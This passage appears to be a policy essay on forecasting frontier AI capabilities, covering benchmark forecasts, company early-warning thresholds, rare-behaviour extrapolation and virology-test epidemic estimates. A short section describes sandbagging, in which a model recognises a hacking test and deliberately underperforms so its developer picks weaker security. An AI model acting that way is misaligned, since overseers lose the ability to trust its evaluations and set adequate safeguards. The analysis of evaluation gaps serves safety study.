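The question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the hardest to settle. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked these risks. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, after small improvements had brought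 its models close to the threshold. The question counts as a Yes in the final scoring, and Epoch AI cites a later model, GPT-5.2, which it thinks meets the original standard.

That reading depends on the old and new ratings being equivalent, but OpenAI had redefined High. In 2023, a model could reach High by either enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or helping someone with basic training create a CBRN threat. The 2025 definition keeps only the second criterion, limits it to known biological and chemical threats, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Enabling an expert to develop a novel threat is rated Critical instead. Metaculus' own copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, was unresolved in July 2026, and its forecast still stood at 10%.

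The choice changes how good the forecasters look. Using the Brier score from earlier, where lower is better and constant answers of 50% earn 0.25, the median forecasts on the rating questions come out as follows:

- CBRN counts as Yes: (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26
- CBRN counts as No: (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.12
- CBRN does not count: (0.16 + 0.1225) / 2 ≈ 0.14

Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill. Whether these forecasts did better than a coin flip also depends on how one disputed rating is interpreted.

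OpenAI's later announcements would give a question writer the same trouble. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said OpenAI was "treating" its new models as High in cybersecurity and biology. In August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said GPT-6 Astra does meet the Critical threshold. A question about whether OpenAI will "report" a Critical model could resolve in August or September, depending on whether "cannot rule out" counts.

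Risk ratings are still worth forecasting to predict what a company will do, because its safeguards depend on them. Test scores are a more direct target for forecasting only model capabilities.

### A statistical forecast of the same tests

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), published a month after the survey closed, used fitted curves instead of opinion to forecast scores on three of the survey's five tests. It predicted, in two steps, the best score that any model would have at a given date.

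The first step goes from release date to general ability. As the measure of ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Pimpale and colleagues took the models that had the highest rating at the time of their release and fitted a straight line:

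rating = *c* × release date + *d*

The second step goes from the rating to a test score. A straight line would not work here, since it would eventually pass 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve to all the models they had tested:

score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The *e* that multiplies the rating is a fitted number, while the e in σ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Suppose that each year of progress adds 1 to *x*. A model that starts at *x* = −2 scores 12%, and its successors score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The same yearly gain in ability adds 15 points at first, 23 in the middle and 15 again near the top. Someone who sees a score rise from 12% to 27% and predicts another 15-point gain the next year will guess too low.

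To forecast a future score, they extended the line to the chosen date, read off the rating and put it into the curve.

They tested this method and five alternatives on past data, using 38 models and six older tests. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups. The errors below are for the leading models and are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.

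| Route to the test score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through a combined score on other tests | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

The combined score did best, but it requires results on many tests for every model, so the researchers chose the Arena rating, which almost every leading model has. The typical error was 9.5 points, but some test periods lasted only two months. The six older tests also consist mostly of questions, whereas Cybench, SWE-bench and RE-Bench require models to use tools over many steps. The backtest's success was therefore limited evidence that the method could predict agent scores a year ahead.

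Pimpale and colleagues made two kinds of forecast for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast used results from their own simple set-up, which gave every model a command line, a way to run Python programs, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where other teams had tuned their tools and instructions to each test. RE-Bench had no such results, so it got only a low-elicitation forecast.

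| Test | Statistical forecast, low | Statistical forecast, high | Survey median | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Only the high forecast can be fairly tested against the outcomes, because they are the best published scores. It made almost the same errors as the survey, too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. Both groups probably missed on Cybench partly because they were extrapolating from the same limited set of past results. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their two Cybench forecasts were close together and suggested that few teams had yet worked on getting high scores on the benchmark. The high forecast could reflect only the work that others had already done and published.

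The overshoot on SWE-bench is harder to explain. Epoch AI considered whether faulty problems had capped the scores but thought only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. Together, the many models it had run solved 87% of the problems, more than any single model did.

The survey respondents did much better on RE-Bench. The researchers had warned that their figure for it might be too low because METR, which supplied the data, had put little effort into elicitation. The researchers had also fitted their curves almost entirely to models that came before "reasoning" models such as o1, which improve their answers by using more computing time. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that some of the team thought the forecasts too cautious for this reason.

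They also forecast when each test would reach a chosen level. For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in 2025, although evaluators ran the model on only five of the seven tasks. For 90% on Cybench, their best guess with high elicitation was also December 2026, with an interval that began in April 2026. Models had passed 90% by April 2026.

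### Which score a forecast means

The gap between the low and high forecasts comes from elicitation, and results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, show how large the effect can be:

| Test | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% |
| Cybench | 20% | 35% |
| RE-Bench | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The lower results on the first two tests come from Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up. Another team almost doubled the SWE-bench score by building better software around the same model. Pimpale and colleagues estimate that a simple set-up would reach 90% in January 2028 and a well-tuned one in March 2026. A forecast of "90% on SWE-bench" that doesn't specify the set-up could therefore be off by almost two years, even if its author is right about the models.

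Computing time matters too, and the simplest way to spend it is to let the model try again. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task that it solves one time in ten:

- 1 attempt: 10%
- 12 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%
- 30 attempts: 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

All three figures describe the same model, so the survey's organisers set rules on attempts for each test. On SWE-bench they accepted only first attempts, because a software engineer at work has no access to the hidden checks that would show which of several attempts was right. They therefore excluded o3's early score of 71.7%, which they understood to be the best of five attempts. On RE-Bench they accepted the best of many attempts, provided the whole run cost less than paying human experts. The 0.61 in the table is the best of 128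 half-hour attempts at each task.

Allowing repeated attempts is often realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked and can try again unless the failed attempts alert the defenders. OpenAI reports its capture-the-flag results as success within 12 attempts. A forecast about what a patient attacker could do should use a similar multi-attempt figure and assume good tools, while a forecast about a casual user should assume a single attempt with ordinary tools.

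Even a carefully specified forecasting question can fail if the test changes. In July 2025 OpenAI replaced many of the exercises in its own hacking test with harder and more recent ones, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. To anyone who had forecast a score on the old set, the change would have made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI re-ran two older models on the new exercises so that their scores could be compared with those of newer models. The survey's organisers had guarded against this problem on Cybench by limiting the question to the 40 original exercises.

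### Cybench reaches its ceiling

Most of the Cybench progress that the forecasters failed to predict came late in 2025. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks tests relevant to AI takeover, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The survey's median of 62% still looked reasonable then, with three months to go. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of 39 exercises, or 82%. The scores come from different testers, so part of the jump may reflect better elicitation.

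The question specified 40 exercises, but Anthropic left one out and used only 39, as noted on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. Counting the missing exercise as a failure would give a score of 80%, which makes little difference here but would have changed the outcome of a question with a threshold of 81%.

Anthropic later cut the set to 35 exercises because of technical constraints. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the company's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average success on a single attempt:

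| Model | Score on 35 exercises |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

Opus 4.5 scored 82% in one set of results and 89% in the other. The choice of exercises could account for all of the difference. If the model failed all four of the exercises that Anthropic dropped, removing them would raise its score from 32 out of 39 (82%) to 32 out of 35 (91%). Accounts of Opus 4.6 also differ somewhat. AI World reports that it reached about 100% only with 30 attempts per exercise, and that Mythos was the first to reach that score with a single attempt.

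Cybench is now saturated. The top models score so high that it no longer separates them, so forecasters need another test to track hacking ability beyond this level. Anthropic had already described Cybench as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released Opus 4.6. Saturation can hide large differences between models. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at hacking, partly because they had compared the two on tests where both scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the April version of Mythos was much better at developing working attacks.

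### Do forecasters expect too little?

In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's organisers judged its median forecast "about right on benchmarks". Most other records show that forecasters expected too little progress.

The oldest comes from the 2022 tournament on threats to human survival that preceded the adversarial collaboration. Its full name is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 169 people took part. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

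| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. But across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there was, so their low forecasts for AI were not simply due to caution about technology in general.

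In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions from the same panel. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then.

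The largest forecasting miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

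Some forecasts, however, overestimated progress. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey but found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every test except FrontierMath. She had been much too pessimistic about revenue, predicting $17 billion. Todd cites an estimate that AI has moved 70–90% as fast as described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that members of the AI Futures Project helped write, although the scenario's revenue figures were too low.

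Differences between the groups of forecasters explain much of the conflict. In the winter of 2024–25, the survey's respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Eight months later, most members of Todd's panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The survey's respondents already expected rapid progress, and many answered after o3's results had shown how fast scores could rise. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting almost three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. There is strong evidence that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress on AI tests. The evidence for people close to the field depends on the test, and revenue is the only measure that nearly everyone underestimated.

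These forecasting records are not fully independent, because a single speed-up in AI progress since 2024 raised scores on many tests at once. Todd thinks this speed-up caused many of his errors, since he had guessed that progress would fall halfway back to its older, slower pace. If progress slowed, the same forecasting habits could produce a series of overestimates.

Extending the current trend is hard to beat. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued each trend, or even one that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, whereas AI scores move quickly. The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's.

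The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. A correlation might have helped settle the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so a link specific to AI could still emerge when the next group of questions resolves in 2030.

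## Early-warning tests in company safety policies

AI companies also depend on forecasts of test results, though these are usually implicit. A company that tests its models for hacking ability in January and again in July has to assume that nothing it trains in between will become dangerous. To make this assumption safer, several companies test for a precursor capability, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. In 2025, Google received a warning about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro from a test of this kind.

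### Google's warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines **critical capability levels**, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards. In early 2025 the framework had two such levels for hacking. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, for example by automating them. It would reach the uplift level if it helped people carry out high-impact attacks at a tenth of the usual cost or less.

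Google compares test results with alert thresholds set "significantly below" the critical levels, according to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It sets each threshold low enough that, while models remain below it, none is likely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. Google calls this gap a safety buffer. The buffer works only if abilities grow without large jumps, an assumption Google calls "approximate continuity".

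Google published this rule but no threshold score for hacking. It gave more detail for AI research, where the threshold is an average score on RE-Bench. Google set that score above the level of human experts because the tasks are short and self-contained, and it expected AI systems to match people on them early. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions without triggering the alert. An early-warning threshold can therefore be above expert performance on the test and still be well below a dangerous level of capability.

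Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking ability with an older collection of capture-the-flag exercises and a new "key skills" test, which has 48 exercises in reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The model had dozens of attempts at each exercise, and one success counted as solving it.

| Exercises solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older collection | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
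| Key skills | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

The older collection revealed little because its easier exercises had become too easy and its hard ones were still too hard. On the key skills test, the model did clearly better than Gemini 2.0. The six hard exercises it solved were at the level of an experienced security professional.

Google concluded that the model had reached neither critical level but had passed the alert threshold for uplift. It thought a revision might reach the critical level "in the next few months", so it started testing hacking ability more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the response to an alert can include protecting the model against theft, training it to refuse harmful requests, and adding filters that detect misuse. The additional tests found no model at the critical level.

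### Did the warning come in time?

Five months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the new model scored 11 out of 12 on the hard key skills exercises. Google had expected the test to become too easy and had prepared 13 harder exercises, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. Google judged that the model was over the alert threshold but still below the critical level. It reached the same conclusion about the next version, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company documents.

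The rise from 6 to 11 overstates the progress somewhat. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and had up to 200 attempts at each exercise. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly.

Google also changed the definition of the critical level between the two models. In September 2025 it replaced the tenfold cut in costs with a requirement that the model provide enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new definition is closer to what people care about but harder for outsiders to check. The published results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have met the old one.

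In biology and related fields, the revision affected the alert itself. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had passed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Under the revised framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro does not reach the alert threshold, although Google kept its safeguards. Google may well have been right to recalibrate, but an alert that stops after the company redefines it is weaker evidence of safety than one that stops because a model did worse.

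By October 2026 Google was limiting who could use its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the model went first to a selected group of trusted security defenders. Google said it had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which is a more realistic demonstration of ability than a practice exercise.

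By Google's own account, the warning gave it enough time to build safeguards and harder tests. The alert came at least five months before Gemini 3 Pro, which was still below the critical level, and about 15 months before Google released Gemini 4 to defenders. The main reservation is that Google wrote the definitions, ran most of the tests and made the final judgement.

The public got less notice. Kahn and Nolan found in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published its first safety report on the model weeks after releasing it. Google's prediction is also impossible to score, because it is consistent both with a model reaching the critical level in three months and with Gemini 3 Pro not having reached it after five months.

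### The forecast inside the policy

When a model stays below the alert threshold, a policy of this kind implies that the model is not dangerous and that its successors will not be dangerous before the next test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true for each of these claims to hold.

The claim about the existing model depends on three assumptions. Evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be necessary steps, so that a model that fails them can't do the dangerous thing in another way. And evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability.

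Google's reports show how hard the first two are to satisfy. To work out how AI could make attacks cheaper, Google asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase in more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. This bases the analysis on real events, but it could miss attacks that only AI makes practical. Google also accepts that its older exercises can rule out full automation but not uplift, since a model that fails them might still help people work faster in phases of an attack that the exercises don't cover.

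The claim about future models needs seven assumptions:

| What has to be true | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps achievable for misuse by people, but not yet; not feasible for AI systems acting on their own |
| The tasks measure the precursor capability | As difficult as for existing models |
| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
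| Evaluators bring out the full precursor capability | Possible for misuse if they have better access than attackers; unclear for AI acting on its own |
| The gap between precursor and danger is large enough to catch the precursor in time | No method predicts the size of the gap, or whether there is one |
| The company tracks everything that makes its models more capable | May be feasible |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record in 2024 |

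Some forecasts have since been checked against results, and the ones for hacking were too low. After only a year, the survey's median forecast for Cybench was off by 20 points and the statistical forecast by 16. A company that had used either one to set its buffer would have had less time than it expected.

The two failures that Barnett and Thiergart warn of need different remedies. More frequent testing helps if the gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one is smaller than the interval between tests, but not if both abilities appear together, perhaps because a single improvement in training produced them.

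A company that tests every major model before release still has reason to predict dangerous abilities earlier. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept that the company can rely on those tests where the worry is misuse. Even if an ability appears suddenly, a thorough test can find it before the public has access to the model, provided that nobody steals the model. Testing before release is not enough if a model might act against its developer's wishes, because such a model could do damage during training or internal use. Safeguards also take time to build, so a company that finds the danger only in its final test may have to delay the release or go ahead without them.

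### A worked example

Suppose a company measures progress in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms. Its effective compute grows tenfold a year. Its models will gain the precursor capability at 10 units and the dangerous one at 40, but the company doesn't know either threshold. The fourfold gap takes log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.60 years to cross, or about 7.2 months.

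The company tests every six months and needs three months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, it runs a test just before the precursor appears:

- **January 1:** the model is just under 10 units and passes. The company assumes it is safe until July.
- **July 1:** the latest model is at about 32 units, and the alert goes off.
- **August 8:** effective compute reaches 40 units, and the dangerous ability appears.
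- **October 1:** the safeguards are ready, almost eight weeks late.

The interval between tests was shorter than the gap, and the warning did come before the danger. It still came too late, because the gap has to cover the test interval and the response time together:

gap ≥ time between tests + time to respond

Here the right-hand side is nine months and the gap is 7.2. The company would be ready in time if it tested within 4.2 months of the precursor's appearance. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point in the six-month interval between tests, the company has a 70% chance of being ready. Its policy of testing twice a year therefore implies a 70% forecast, which it may never have calculated.

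Testing every four months would bring the total down to seven months, just within the gap. But if growth sped up to thirtyfold a year, the gap would shrink to 4.9 months and this schedule would also fail. Poor elicitation shortens the gap too. If weak tools delay detection of the precursor until 20 units, only a twofold gap remains, which lasts 3.6 months at the original rate of growth.

### Where the testing effort goes

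The example assumes that a test always detects an ability the system has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of tests that can miss. It places all dangers on a single scale, *y*, and gives the tests at each point of the scale a sensitivity, *r*(*y*). Evaluators estimate a system's danger by the highest level that any test has detected. Since the model allows no false alarms, this estimate is a lower bound on the system's actual danger.

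Suppose the true level has risen past a danger threshold *y*\* to some higher level *y*. The chance that the tests have detected the crossing is:

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. Tests below the threshold contribute nothing, because passing them doesn't show that the system has crossed it. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of detecting the crossing is 1 − e^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)). One unit past the threshold, it is 86% for *k* = 2 and 39% for *k* = 0.5.

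Bova and colleagues worked through cases with a scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. Their results correspond to these two values of *k*. The lag is how far, on average, the system gets past the threshold before a test detects the crossing, counting only the cases where a test detects it.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|
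| High at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Low at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| High up to level 6, very low above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Low up to level 6, very low above | About 40% | 1.27 |

The last row has a shorter average lag than the second, although its tests are worse. The average leaves out crossings that no test ever detects, and when the tests at the top of the scale are weak, many crossings that would have been detected late are never detected. Reporting only the average lag would therefore make the worse set of tests look better.

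If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, even the evaluators with the better tests have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing. Putting nearly all the effort into the most severe dangers also works poorly, because the lag grows by about one unit and the evaluators badly underestimate how dangerous the system has become until it reaches those levels. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it.

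The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't fall neatly on one scale, but the model describes Google's position in 2025 quite well. Google's older exercises were either too easy or too hard, with little in between, and the key skills test filled the gap. The 13 multi-stage exercises then added harder tasks before Gemini 3 Pro had quite reached the top of the old tests. Without them, Google would have known that Gemini 3 Pro had nearly reached the top of the key skills test, but little about how much further it could go.

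Bova and colleagues also list reasons evaluators may fail to act on a detection. One is motivated reasoning, in which a company facing a deadline dismisses early warnings as false positives and spends its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. Google's second look at Deep Think may have been sound, but an outsider would need the underlying analysis to judge whether it was.

### From ten thousand queries to a billion

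A test result can also mislead because users will send a model far more queries than any evaluator does. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in a million queries, and a company tests it with 10,000. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million queries, a company that tests it on 10,000 queries will almost certainly get a clean result. If users then send a billion queries, the expected number of dangerous answers is 1,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean result on 10,000 queries rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries.

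Running a billion test queries would be expensive, so Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to extrapolate from a small test. They examined each query's probability of producing the behaviour rather than just counting how often the behaviour occurred. An average rate of one in a million could mean that every query carries the same tiny risk, or that one query in a million produces the behaviour every time. The second case is much worse, because anyone who finds that query can reuse it. A developer can calculate the probability that a query produces a specific harmful text from the model's word-by-word probabilities, even if the text never appears in testing.

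The method tracks the riskiest query in a sample. A larger sample is likely to include a riskier query, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase in risk is regular enough to predict. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest of *n* queries, then log(−log *p*) falls roughly along a straight line as log *n* rises. A developer fits the line to the riskiest queries in the test and extends it to larger samples.

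In an invented case, the riskiest of 100 test queries has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. A straight line means that it shrinks by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance for the riskiest query |
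|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The behaviour would probably never occur in the test, but a million queries would likely include one that produces it for anyone who repeats that query a few hundred times.

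Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This improves on counting failures, but going from 10,000 queries to a billion is a factor of 100,000, well beyond that range. The forecast also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, whereas people trying to misuse a model will search for exceptions.

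### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is another reason to doubt a test result that shows no dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a test of its hacking ability and deliberately does badly, so that its developer chooses security measures that are too weak. Further training can sometimes force a model to show what it can do, but only if people have examples of the skill to train it on, and they have none for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

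Google tests some of the abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through deception, such as working out details of its own situation and acting without attracting suspicion. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the 11 exercises on working out its situation, and Gemini 3 Pro solved three. Google took the low scores as evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was very unlikely to cause such harm. This reasoning is sensible for a weak model but becomes less reliable as models improve, because a model that could hide its abilities could do so on these exercises. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate part on awareness of evaluations and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of biological and related risks.

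### A duty to forecast

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make companies publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them before independent experts. If a company can't justify an assumption for a high-risk system, they think development should stop. They say nobody can currently justify several of the seven assumptions about future models, so a strict version of this rule would stop much of frontier development. A milder version would only require companies to state their forecasts so others could check them.

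The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to the milder version. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They also have to explain their assumptions and how uncertain the estimate is.

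If Google had replaced "next few months" with an estimate of this kind, such as a 30% chance of reaching the critical level by the end of 2025, others could have scored its forecast. However, the code does not require companies to publish their full safety frameworks, so regulators may be the only ones able to check how accurate the forecasts were.

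## A virology test and the forecast risk of an epidemic

An alert threshold determines when a company adds safeguards, but it doesn't give the probability of a disaster, and a government needs a rough estimate of that probability to decide how much to spend on biosecurity. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration, asked specialists to estimate it. One question was how much more likely a deadly epidemic would become if AI matched a team of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three most common public biorisk tests.

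### What the test asks

SecureBio, an organisation that works on pandemic prevention, built the VCT to measure practical laboratory knowledge that exam questions miss. Much laboratory work consists of finding out why an experiment failed, and researchers often pass on the know-how for this only in conversation. Each question therefore describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

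According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover methods useful for both medicine and misuse, but SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

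The solver either writes an answer or picks the correct statements from a list. In the list version, an answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no others. If a question had five statements, someone guessing at random would be right about one time in 32.

SecureBio gave expert virologists only questions from the areas they had named as their strengths, and they averaged 22.1%. The score was low partly because each official answer is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Models are better at it, probably because their training data contains the views of many specialists. A high score therefore shows that a model can give the advice a small group of virologists would agree on, but it doesn't show whether a person can follow that advice successfully in a laboratory.

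| | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% |

OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat all of them, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had shortly before.

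The 2026 scores come from versions of the models with some or all of their biological safeguards switched off, so they overstate the help an ordinary user would get. Scores also depend on the set-up. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, is for the model without Codex, the OpenAI software SecureBio used in its main tests.

SecureBio has since written a second version of the VCT that is harder to answer by shortcuts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for the model on both versions, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead over the experts. Scores may still level off well below 100%, because SecureBio has found questions on which models consistently disagree with the official answer, and it is not always clear which answer is right.

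### What the experts forecast in 2025

The institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Everyone estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability, such as a particular result on a test in the first quarter of 2026.

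Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

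The superforecasters' results were similar. On the experts' figures, a strong VCT result makes an epidemic five times as likely. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and more if the typical death toll would be much higher.

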